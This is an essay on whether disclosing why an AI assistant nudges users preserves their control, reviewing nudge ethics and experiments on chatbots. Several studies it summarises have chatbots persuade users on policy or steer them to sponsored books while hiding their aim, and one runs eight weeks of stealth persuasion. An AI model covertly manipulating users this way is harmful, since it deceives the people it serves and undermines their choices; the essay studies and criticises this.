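# Does explaining the reason behind an AI's nudge protect or erode user control?

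## What an AI's nudge is and what it means to keep control

Many AI assistants now offer help that nobody asked for, including advice on when to start a task, how much of it to do, and when to stop. For example, a programmer saves an afternoon's changes to her code, and the assistant in her editor displays the message "Now is a good time to review this." She opens the review, which finds six bugs. The assistant then displays "Let's fix only the first bug," and after she fixes it, "Let's stop here."

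These are procedural suggestions, which concern how to proceed (here timing, scope and closure) rather than which answer is right. She is free to ignore all three, but in practice she will go along with some of them. Adding a reason may leave the decision with her by giving her something to check, but it may also just make the suggestion harder to turn down. There is evidence for both effects, much of it from experiments on other kinds of advice, so it matters exactly what each experiment explained and measured.

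### Nudges, defaults and recommended answers

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people while leaving every option open. The economist Richard Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein popularised the term, which comes from behavioural economics, in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*, counts reminders, warnings and GPS directions as nudges but excludes taxes, fines and subsidies because they change what a choice costs.

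A default is what happens if a person does nothing. Defaults are among the best-known nudges, and procedural suggestions tend to include one. If the programmer ignores "now is a good time to review this", no review takes place, but if she ignores "let's stop here", the work has stopped anyway. Inertia therefore makes her less likely to follow the first suggestion and more likely to follow the second, although the messages look alike and she is equally free to refuse either. Thaler and Sunstein call this tendency to accept the default the "yeah, whatever" heuristic.

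Of the classic examples of nudges, the GPS is most like a procedural suggestion. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, uses it to argue that many nudges help people reach a destination they chose themselves, and that the ethical objections are then much weaker, at least if we trust the people who claim to be helping. A suggestion about timing can help in this way. Suggestions about scope and closure fit the comparison less well, because how many bugs to fix is part of the destination. An assistant that displays "let's stop here" with five known bugs outstanding is suggesting that the user stop short of it.

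Some designs shape how a person proceeds but are not nudges. For example, an interface can withhold the AI's answer until the user has committed to her own, which researchers call cognitive forcing. *Thinking Twice* (2026) distinguishes this from nudging because forcing is not meant to leave the choice free. An assistant that closed the programmer's session would not be nudging either, for the same reason.

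A nudge differs from a recommended answer because whether it is right depends on the moment and on what the user wants. "This line causes the crash" is true or false whenever it appears and whoever reads it, but a user can refuse "Let's stop here" while thinking it sensible advice for somebody else, or for tomorrow. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a coding assistant that offers suggestions unasked. The seven professional developers who tried an early version often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, rather than because they disapproved of the content. A count of accepted and rejected suggestions would not have distinguished these reasons.

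### Three things that all go by the name "explaining"

If the programmer asks why she is seeing the message "now is a good time to review this", at least three different replies would count as an explanation.

The assistant could give her an explanation of the advice, meaning reasons why the recommended option is correct: "People catch more mistakes when they review code while it is still fresh in their minds." It could state its trigger rule, the rule or signal that made it offer the suggestion at this moment: "This message appears whenever you save more than 200 changed lines." Or it could make a purpose disclosure, which says what the AI is trying to get the user to do and for whom: "This message is here to get you to review more of your code before you share it, and your company's quality team switched it on."

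The replies are independent. The point about fresh minds could be true even if the assistant has no information about how fresh hers is, and 200 changed lines could trigger the message no matter who wanted it there.

People who write about transparency easily confuse the three. In *Reaching the last mile?*, Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) analyse how European law would treat a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke, and they compare acceptable nudges with manipulative ones. Under their transparency principle, designers should explain a suggestion's purpose. Their acceptable example is "Based on your rehab plan, it's time for your daily hand exercises", and their manipulative one is "You should do your exercises now." But the acceptable example mostly adds a trigger rule. The patient learns that a schedule produced the message, while the purpose stays implicit.

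The philosophy paper *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of facts a nudger might disclose: environmental facts (the form registers you as an organ donor unless you tick a box), effect facts (this makes registration more likely) and nudger facts (someone designed the form this way to get more donors). A purpose disclosure is roughly a nudger fact. Trigger rules, which determine when a nudge appears, have no obvious place in this scheme, probably because its examples are forms and cafeteria shelves, which look the same to everybody all day. A proactive assistant, which offers help without being asked, chooses when to nudge.

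When an AI makes a procedural suggestion, the user often needs to know the rule that triggered it. If the AI says "let's stop here" and explains that it suggests stopping when all the automatic tests pass, a programmer who remembers that nobody wrote tests for the payment code can overrule it immediately. If it instead explains that it suggests stopping when the usage allowance is nearly exhausted, she learns that the suggestion had nothing to do with the state of her code. A general argument for taking breaks would not have told her that.

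Users do ask why an AI nudged them. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026), a researcher secretly played an AI assistant while 14 people explored a public dashboard of data on fatal police use of force. In interviews afterwards, participants wanted to know what the assistant had paid attention to and why it had stepped in. One wondered whether their voice, their cursor movements or both had triggered it.

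Experiments on overreliance mostly test explanations of the AI's advice, in what *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes as the conventional set-up, where the AI presents a recommendation or prediction and the user accepts or rejects it. Most experiments on disclosed nudges tell people that a default exists and what it is for. There is much less evidence on procedural suggestions such as when to stop searching. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) calls it unclear how an interface's feedback should help people regulate how long they search and when they quit. The findings on answers and defaults therefore apply only partly to procedural suggestions. They are good evidence about how people react to hearing a reason, but weaker evidence about what people do with a rule they can check against their own situation.

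### Four abilities

"Control" here means decision authority, the user's practical power to accept, change, refuse or switch off a suggestion in line with their own aims. To have that power, the user must be able to notice the suggestion, understand it, refuse it easily, and change the rule behind it.

A user who sees "let's stop here" on a screen can easily mistake it for a report that the work is finished, and so not notice the nudge. In *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, Saghai (2013) sets three conditions for resisting a nudge easily: the person can become aware of the pressure, they can inhibit the response it triggers, and their circumstances don't undermine either capacity. De Marco and Douglas disagree, arguing that someone with firm enough aims can resist a nudge without ever noticing it. Both positions assume that the person already has aims. Saghai accepts that the test of easy resistance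 doesn't apply when the influence creates a preference from scratch, which seems common with procedural suggestions. For example, many people start reviewing code with no view about how many bugs they mean to fix.

Understanding a suggestion means knowing enough about it to judge it, which doesn't require agreeing with it. In a second study, Khan and colleagues gave 16 people a working assistant with a log of its decisions, including decisions to stay silent. Some participants understood the assistant's stated reason for staying silent but still thought the decision was wrong.

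From the start, a nudge was supposed to be easy to refuse. Saghai quotes Thaler and Sunstein's requirement that a nudge be "easy and cheap to avoid", and notes that they admitted having no clear definition of "easily avoided". The small effort of refusing adds up when an assistant makes suggestions all day. "Dismissing the dialog is annoying," one developer told Kuo and colleagues after a week with their tool.

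The difference between explanation and control is most visible when a user wants to change the rule. One of Khan and colleagues' participants read the log and responded, "Don't stay silent next time," but neither reading nor objecting changed what the assistant would do next time. Participants could change that in a settings panel, which let them limit what the assistant perceived, turn off kinds of help, and cap its initiative at staying silent, asking first, or helping directly. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) recommends also letting users specify the triggers themselves, in terms they can observe, such as a period of inactivity.

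The EU's AI Act has a similar list for the people who oversee high-risk systems, a far narrower group than the users of a code editor. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, an overseer must be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The list does not include rewriting the rule that generates the suggestions. For users of an everyday assistant, that ability may matter most, because without it a programmer has to keep rejecting the same suggestion or switch the assistant off.

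An explanation can help a user understand a nudge and may help them notice it, but it cannot make the nudge easier to refuse or add a settings panel that the system lacks. Acceptance rates alone are therefore weak evidence of who made the decision. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of wearable assistants, makes the related recommendation that researchers test whether wearers can notice, correct, cancel and recover from mistaken help while they carry on with what they were doing.

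### Ten pieces of advice, five of them wrong

The experiments use two narrower terms. Overreliance is following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour and should not be confused with trust. A programmer can distrust the assistant and still go along with "let's stop here" because it is late.

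Suppose an AI gives ten pieces of advice on yes-or-no questions, five right and five wrong. One person follows only the five right ones. Another follows three of the right ones and two of the wrong. A study that recorded only how often people agreed with the AI would score them the same, because each followed five of the ten. But they differ in discrimination, which is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. A third person, who follows all ten, has no discrimination and a very strong acceptance bias, which is a general readiness to accept advice whether it is right or wrong. A fourth, who rejects all ten, shows no overreliance but also has no discrimination.

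*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments in this field, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that centres on telling good suggestions from poor ones and also requires people to act on that judgement. Someone who sees that a suggestion is poor and takes it anyway does not meet this definition.

All of these measures require a known correct answer. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, the usual ones depend on somebody knowing which output was correct, so they fail when advice is open-ended or a matter of taste. "Let's fix only the first bug" can't be checked against such an answer. The nearest substitute is the user's own aim. If she wanted a release without known bugs and ended up with five, the suggestion was wrong. This test works when she had such an aim and somebody recorded it.

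In these terms, the disagreement about explaining is between two predictions. If explanation protects the user, she can check the reason against what she already knows, so she rejects more of the bad suggestions and still accepts the good ones. If explanation persuades her, she takes the reason as another argument for saying yes, or just as a sign that the assistant is competent, and accepts more suggestions, good and bad. The second person above, who starts with three right and two wrong, can illustrate both predictions. The figures are invented.

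| | Right advice followed (of 5) | Wrong advice followed (of 5) | Good decisions (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Reason given, and it protects | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Reason given, and it persuades | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Acceptance of right advice rises by the same amount under both predictions, so an experiment must include wrong advice to tell them apart. Each prediction may also hold for a different kind of explanation. An explanation of the advice is an argument for accepting it, but an explanation of what triggers the message is not. For example, if a programmer has just renamed one variable in 300 places and reads "This message appears whenever you save more than 200 changed lines", she can see at once that the message doesn't apply to her.

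## Why disclosure is thought to protect the user, and the main objections

The hope that a stated reason will protect people comes from the earlier debate over government nudges, where critics worried that nudges might work only on people who hadn't noticed them. If so, telling people about a nudge should give them back control over their choice.

Many later writers start from the argument in Bovens's *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008). One of his main examples is a school cafeteria that puts the healthy food first in the line, because students tend to take what they reach first. Being first in a line is no reason to eat a carrot, so Bovens thinks a student who takes carrots because of their position is not fully in control of what she does. When people learn that something like this is influencing them, they tend to correct for it. For example, car buyers will add an expensive radio on the day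 they buy the car, but would never spend that much on the same radio a day later. Once somebody points this out, they try to be more consistent. Bovens admits he doesn't know whether they will skip the radio, since some may decide that it must be worth buying the next day too.

Bovens infers that nudges "work best in the dark", which would mean that disclosure protects people by weakening the nudge. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications, mostly about defaults, and found no such weakening. But Bovens also argues for disclosure on ethical grounds that don't depend on this prediction. He wants people who object to a nudge to be able to spot it, and a check on governments that might use the same technique for something else.

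### Announcing a technique and marking each use of it

Bovens distinguishes two ways a government can be open about nudging. It can announce that it will use a certain type of technique, or it can make each instance (each "token") recognisable to the person it affects.

Bovens argues that the announcement is not enough. Suppose a government splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for anyone to notice, and tells the public that it does this sort of thing. Thaler and Sunstein would still object, because nobody can monitor an invisible influence. Bovens agrees, and adds that voters who approved the carrot pictures would have no way of knowing if the government later spliced in advertisements for itself, whereas anyone in the cafeteria can see where the carrots are.

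But he doesn't ask the cafeteria to put up a sign explaining the layout. It is enough for him that "a watchful person would be able to identify the intention" and complain about it.

This compromise works less well for a proactive assistant. The programmer whose editor displays "Now is a good time to review this" could learn about the type of nudge from a help page saying that the assistant sometimes suggests reviews. Disclosing the instance would take a line under the message saying that it appears after 200 changed lines. Without that line, she can't see the trigger rule, and watching more closely won't help much, because a message triggered by the size of her changes looks exactly like one triggered by the end of the company's sales quarter. She might work out the rule by keeping notes for a few weeks, but hardly anyone would do that. In this respect an undisclosed trigger is closer to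 the spliced image than to the carrots, so Bovens's reasoning seems to require more disclosure from the assistant than from the cafeteria.

The timing of disclosure also matters. Pajmon and Strle, in *The Transparency of Nudging*, contrast nudges that people can see in advance with ones they recognise only afterwards, such as fake cracks painted on a road to slow drivers down. Drivers who regularly use the road learn to expect the cracks. Similarly, if an assistant said "let's stop here" and explained why only in a weekly summary, the explanation would help the programmer with the next week's decisions but come too late for the decision to stop.

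De Marco and Douglas object that recognising a nudge may do little to help a person resist it. Bovens's condition also requires the person being nudged to detect the nudge, and that person may be tired or busy, which is often when an assistant suggests stopping.

Thaler and Sunstein's own safeguard, the publicity condition, puts the burden on the nudger instead. Taken from the philosopher John Rawls, it says that a government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. Pajmon and Strle describe it as requiring officials to be ready to disclose their methods and motives. A nudger can meet this condition without the nudged person ever learning of the nudge. *Transparency and nudging*, a review of the experiments, observes that policymakers may disclose their general use of nudges in public records, which leaves open whether anybody can spot an individual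 nudge.

### Is open influence ever manipulative?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. They distinguish it from persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's ability to decide, and from coercion, which takes away the acceptable alternatives. Once people know that someone is trying to get them to do something, they can weigh that fact along with everything else.

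They illustrate this with someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If her friends parade martinis in front of her, they tempt her but don't manipulate her, because she knows what they are doing. If other friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she stays sober, those friends have manipulated her, even though she does what she thinks best.

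If manipulation is hidden influence, disclosure removes it by definition. Sunstein has asked what exactly must be disclosed, for example, whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarettes must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues think it need not. They call an influence hidden if it defeats assumptions that people can normally rely on. Smokers assume that health officials put the pictures there to discourage smoking. If the alcohol lobby had paid for them to move people from smoking to drinking, the influence would have been hidden even though the pictures were in plain view.

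This answer fits procedural suggestions well. An assistant might display "let's stop here" because the usage allowance has nearly run out. The programmer will probably assume the message is about her code, so the influence is hidden in this sense even though she has read every word. Stating the trigger rule or the purpose would correct that assumption.

Other philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden, and Susser and colleagues discuss several of their examples. Robert Noggle, who thinks manipulators push people's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ideally should be, cites Satan tempting Christ in the wilderness. Anne Barnhill's example is a blatant guilt trip, and Moti Gorin's is an employee who hopes to win a promotion by openly trying to make a recovering alcoholic co-worker relapse. Susser and colleagues reply that a victim who can't resist has been coerced, and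 one who can resist but doesn't has been persuaded by bad reasons.

That reply preserves the definition but has two weaknesses. Gorin's employee has taken no options away, so "coercion" doesn't fit well, and "persuaded by bad reasons" is close to what the critics were objecting to. On a rival view in digital ethics, manipulation is careless influence. Roughly, the manipulator wants a certain effect and doesn't care whether the other person gets good reasons for it, which is possible even when the influence is entirely open.

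When Uber drivers tried to log out, the app sometimes asked whether they were sure, told them that demand was high, and added "Make more money, don't stop now!" It also told some drivers how close they were to an arbitrary earnings figure, such as $330. These suggestions about when to stop were designed to exploit people's preoccupation with goals. Susser and colleagues judge that the messages are not manipulative, because they are neither hidden nor closely targeted, but think a small change could make them so. They would worry about manipulation if the app kept much the same wording but timed the message to a driver's bills coming due, and hid that from the driver.

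Their distinction works well for deciding what an assistant should disclose, but it is a poor guide to whether the user keeps decision authority. This is because a driver who knows exactly what the $330 message is for may still drive another hour that he had meant to spend at home.

### Knowing how a nudge works

A more hopeful argument is that people who understand a nudge can use it for themselves. In 2017, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted nudges with "boosts", which build skills. For instance, patients can be taught to restate a percentage risk as a number of people out of a thousand. Boosts have to be open, since people can't choose to use a skill they don't know about. Samuli Reijula and Hertwig later extended the idea to self-nudging, in which people learn how a nudge works and then set it up for themselves, for example by keeping fruit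 at eye level at home.

A user who understands the reason for a nudge can adopt it, change it or drop it. The programmer who learns that reviews go better on small changes could keep the trigger at 200 lines, lower it to 50, or turn the nudge off because she reviews everything on Fridays anyway. This gives her control over the rule itself, beyond accepting or dismissing each message.

Bovens saw little to object to in people nudging themselves. But he pointed out that although a dieter chooses freely when she rearranges her fridge, she is no more autonomous than before when she later reaches for the carrots at the front. He also thought that nudging yourself works best when you half forget you have done it. So knowing about a nudge may help people most when they set it up, and less when it later affects them.

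Boosts and self-nudges also need time, motivation, and surroundings that people can change. Someone who understands how a school cafeteria's layout affects food choices still can't rearrange it. Similarly, the programmer can't adjust a trigger rule if the editor has no setting for it, so disclosing the rule may only leave her responsible for resisting the nudge.

Bovens worries that constant nudging could make people less able to run their own lives, which would be a reason to favour building skills anyway. He calls this an empirical question that is difficult to test. If he is right, studies that measure only whether someone accepted a given suggestion would miss the harm.

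### Advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest

All these arguments assume that disclosure at worst does nothing. Experiments on human advisers suggest that it can do harm.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known of these in 2005. Some participants estimated the value of jars of coins seen only briefly and from a distance. Others, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimates were accurate, and the rest more when the estimates were too high. They told only some of the estimators about the second arrangement.

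| | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser paid for accuracy | about $16 | about $14 |
| Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure did make estimators more sceptical. Their estimates were about $6 below the advice when they knew of the conflict, compared with about $3 when they didn't. But the advice had risen by $4, so the extra caution wasn't enough to offset the increase. Estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, and the advisers earned more.

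The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount their advice, and that they may also feel morally permitted to exaggerate because the other person has been warned. The second explanation is a version of the worry that disclosure shifts responsibility onto the person who receives it.

The damage came largely from advisers who changed their advice after disclosure, and an AI assistant with a fixed trigger rule wouldn't change its nudges because a notice was added. But the people who write the rule could change it. A company that has disclosed that its assistant promotes longer sessions may feel freer to promote them harder. The other half of the result applies more directly to AI assistants. People who learned about a bias corrected for it, but by too little. They had no good way of knowing how large the bias was, and a programmer couldn't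 learn its size from a disclosure of the nudge's purpose alone.

Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found a different problem in experiments published in 2013. Advisers recommended the worse of two lotteries because they would earn a bonus if the other person chose it. When the advisers disclosed the bonus, people trusted the advice less but became more likely to follow it. They knew that refusing would cost the adviser the bonus, and felt some obligation to help. This pressure fell when the disclosure came from a third party, when the adviser didn't know that the other person had been told, when people could change their minds later, or when they could decide in private.

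This pressure should usually be weaker with software, because a programmer who dismisses a message box doesn't deprive anyone of a bonus. It could return when a disclosure names a person or group with a stake in her answer. For example, she has good reason to want to know whose aim a message serves, and "Your company's quality team switched this on" gives her that information. But it also makes refusing the assistant something like refusing her employer, especially if the team can see which messages she dismisses. Sah and colleagues' results suggest keeping the disclosure while making the refusal private and easy to reverse.

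### What AI developers have written down

Anthropic includes a version of the publicity condition in its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way Claude would not be comfortable disclosing. Anthropic also tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to avoid techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

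The disclosure test rules out influence that depends on the user not knowing about it. An assistant that displays "you've earned a break" because the company wants to cut computing costs would fail the test, since revealing the true reason would spoil the effect. A message timed to a user's low mood would also fail.

The test permits influence that the influencer isn't embarrassed by. Uber could have openly explained its $330 message, and a company can be willing to disclose a trigger rule without ever showing it to users. The test also leaves out whether the user can easily refuse or change the rule. The constitution's separate ban on exploiting biases covers some of this gap, including the $330 message. It is less clear how the ban applies to "let's stop here", which may be a sincere and well-founded suggestion but still owe much of its effect to inertia.

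OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (October 2025), committed the company not to let its models be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". For OpenAI's own consumer products, it also promised transparency about the important rules and reasons behind the models' behaviour, provided "primarily through this Model Spec". In Bovens's terms, this is mostly openness about types. A user could read the whole document without learning why a particular suggestion had just appeared, although OpenAI also promised further transparency when it adapted a model's behaviour in significant ways.

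OpenAI has since revised the document and published the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document had been reorganised around five values, two of which bear on nudges. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model does, while human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". The agency value requires more than disclosure, since an influence can be fully disclosed and still leave people less able to choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice.

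Many proactive assistants are products that other companies build on these models, and the October 2025 text was weaker for those products. OpenAI encouraged outside developers to follow its transparency principles but did not require it. In the same document, it warned that users may not know about a developer's instructions to the model, and that the developer's goals may differ from theirs. If the programmer's editor came from such a developer, the rule behind "let's stop here" could be in instructions she never sees.

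## What happens when people are told a nudge's purpose

Researchers have tested many times whether people follow a default less when they learn its purpose, and have more recently run similar tests with chatbots that promote a policy or a product. People who learn the purpose of a default go along with it about as often as before, and sometimes more often. But when people learn that a chatbot has instructions to change their opinion, they change it about half as much. Bovens's view that nudges work best when people are unaware of them fits the chatbot results but not the default results.

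### Defaults that come with a reason

The meta-analysis by Bruns and colleagues covers 117 comparisons of the same nudge with and without disclosure, with 15,855 participants. In 55 of them, the outcome was what people chose. Disclosed nudges were slightly more effective on average, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). If half of people stick with an unexplained default, an effect of that size would mean roughly 55% stick with it after an explanation.

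The other 62 comparisons measured perceptions, reactions and intentions, such as whether people trusted the source or felt that the nudge threatened their freedom. Disclosing the nudge made no detectable difference to these.

Bruns and colleagues call the effect on choices robust and medium-sized, which seems generous. Even 0.2 is small by the usual conventions, and the estimate depends heavily on how one corrects for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing results to stay unpublished. Two standard corrections, which estimate what a very precise study would find, put the effect slightly below zero, with intervals that include zero. A third, which models how likely a non-significant result is to get published, raises it to 0.40. There is some reason to prefer the third method when results vary this much between studies, but it's hard to have much confidence in any one number when the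 corrected estimates differ even in sign.

The advantage also disappeared when Bruns and colleagues looked only at studies that included a group with no nudge. That group matters because a disclosure can influence people by itself. In several studies, the message that revealed the default also asked participants to help the researchers. Some people will help when asked, whether or not a box is already ticked for them, so their extra compliance is not evidence about disclosed defaults in general.

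About 88% of the effects come from defaults, and nearly all the studies took place online or in a laboratory with little at stake. The only two field experiments were about take-away food, and disclosure made almost no difference in either. So the evidence doesn't suggest that disclosure weakens defaults, though it doesn't establish that it strengthens them.

This makes sense because defaults work partly through inertia and partly because people treat them as recommendations. A message about the default may get people to think about a choice they would otherwise have skipped, but an explanation can also make the recommendation more convincing. These two effects may roughly cancel out. "Let's stop here" could work in both ways too.

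### The 11-minute study

Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, ran an experiment showing how much the wording of a disclosure can matter. They recruited people online for a study of about ten minutes. After the consent form, participants had to choose which study to complete from five length categories, ranging from under 9 minutes to over 15. The researchers told them they would get the agreed payment for 11 minutes whichever they chose, and preselected the category of 11 to 13 minutes.

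Everyone also saw a data protection notice. One group's notice didn't mention the default. A second group read an explanation of why the researchers had preselected that category, along with a statement that the law required the explanation. A third group read the same explanation, but with a statement that it was voluntary. The team ran the experiment twice, with 54 to 70 people in each group.

| Share who kept the default | No explanation | Explanation required by law | Explanation volunteered |
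|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 61% | 57% | 94% |
| Study 2 | 44% | 53% | 71% |

The 94% is hard to interpret because in Study 1 only the volunteered explanation appeared in large type inside a bright frame. Afterwards, 89% of the people who saw that version could pick the default's purpose from a list of four, compared with 42% of those who saw the legal version. Most people in the legal group apparently hadn't taken in the explanation.

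In Study 2, the two explanations were equally prominent and people understood them about equally well (84% and 80%), but people kept the default more often when the explanation was voluntary. Since both groups had the same information about the default, the difference presumably comes from what they thought of the people who gave it. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, people saw someone who volunteered a purpose as more sincere, which partly explained why they complied more.

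People who volunteer their motives may well deserve a little more trust. But any company can add "we chose to tell you this" to a message, whether or not it is sincere, and those words wouldn't help a programmer decide whether to stop working.

It is also unclear whether the extra compliance was good for the participants. Every category paid the same, so anyone who only wanted the money should have picked a study under 9 minutes. Participants who kept the default gave the researchers a few extra unpaid minutes, though some may have been glad to do that once they knew the reason. Paunov and colleagues warn that disclosure might stop working when the purpose conflicts with people's interests or deep convictions, and they think such conflicts are likely with commercial and political defaults.

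### Telling people that a chatbot wants to change their mind

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) studied political persuasion by having 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of an unnamed campaign. Each participant rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with the chatbot, and then rated the policy again. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal its goal.

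The chatbot was the same for everyone and had no information about which notice, if any, a participant had seen. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card and a banner stating that they were chatting with an AI, the kind of disclosure EU law now requires. For the last group, the card also included a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, the position it would argue for, the text of the instructions, and a note about its method.

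Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the full card. The label didn't reduce persuasion because 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of the group with no notice even remembered seeing a label. Labels on written messages haven't reduced persuasion either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether the label attributed them to an AI or a human expert.

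People who saw the full card stayed engaged. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice (3.4 compared with 3.0 after the two compulsory rounds) and reported looking harder for flaws in the arguments. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they weren't significantly angrier. They seem to have made use of the warning. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about flaw-finding only after the second rating, so they can't show that it caused the smaller change in opinion. They also tested the card only as a whole, on issues they chose because chatbots had changed opinions on them before.

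A much shorter warning had a similar effect in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned people that chatbots can have motives besides accuracy, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present information selectively. This general warning reduced the change in people's political opinions by about 46%. It didn't significantly reduce their trust in generative AI overall, which suggests that they weren't dismissing everything a chatbot says.

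DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how a warning about political bias affects a chatbot's ability to persuade. Their 2,144 American participants each believed something that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, had three rounds of conversation to talk them out of it. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

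The strongest message reduced persuasion by 28%. Without any message, 34% of participants gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22% after the strongest one. As in the British experiment, participants responded to the message by arguing more, and the transcripts showed little sign that they had become lazier or more dismissive.

### Sponsored books

Warnings had much less effect when people were shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and the readers expected to receive the book they chose. The software picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so somebody who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

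| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to steer people | 61.2% |
| Same, with an advance warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to steer people and hide it | 40.7% |

The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, but the warning and labels may still have had an effect. Given the sample size, the result is compatible with anything from no benefit to a drop of about 12 points. The comparison is also a little less reliable because the researchers ran the two conditions in separate studies a couple of weeks apart. Still, a drop of about 20 points, which would have halved the chatbot's influence, looks very unlikely.

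One reason may be that people didn't connect the labels with what the chatbot was doing. Afterwards, the researchers asked people which books, if any, the chatbot had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias. The average score was 35% with the labels and 18% without. When the researchers later revealed everything, people who had seen the labels changed their minds about keeping the book as often as people who hadn't.

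Salvi and colleagues suspect that people read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and didn't apply it to the chatbot's advice. The chatbot praised sponsored books and linked them to the reader's tastes, but it also played down the other books by adding caveats or describing them in a flat line or two. Playing down the other books predicted people's choices better than the praise did. Readers can't tell from a label on one book that the chatbot has undersold the other four. The chatbot also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

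An assistant that suggests stopping could do the same thing by describing the benefits of a break at length and mentioning the five remaining bugs in half a sentence. The programmer could read an accurate notice that the assistant promotes breaks and still not know what she had missed about the bugs.

### Covert and open persuasion

The last row of the table shows that the chatbot that hid its aim persuaded fewer people. But the instruction to be subtle also changed what the chatbot wrote, and such changes account for nearly all of the drop. For example, its descriptions of sponsored books had been 67 words longer than its descriptions of the others, and this gap shrank to 29 words. So the result doesn't show whether withholding a disclosure would protect people if a company left everything else the same. It does show that a persuader who hides an aim can't push as hard without revealing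 it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found the same drawback in everyday use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Other users had the normal chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had a single conversation, inside a survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

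Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

This was not a test of disclosure either, because the covert group saw much less argument than the open group. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered an argument about basic income, and when the subject came up, the chatbot typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But even among people who received the covert arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.07 standard deviations.

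Recognising persuasion is not enough to stop it from working. People who had the open conversation were far more likely to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 1.55 standard deviations compared with a neutral chat), but the conversation still changed their minds. Users in the covert group were slightly more likely than others to think so (by 0.13 standard deviations), and slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot.

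### Persuasion knowledge

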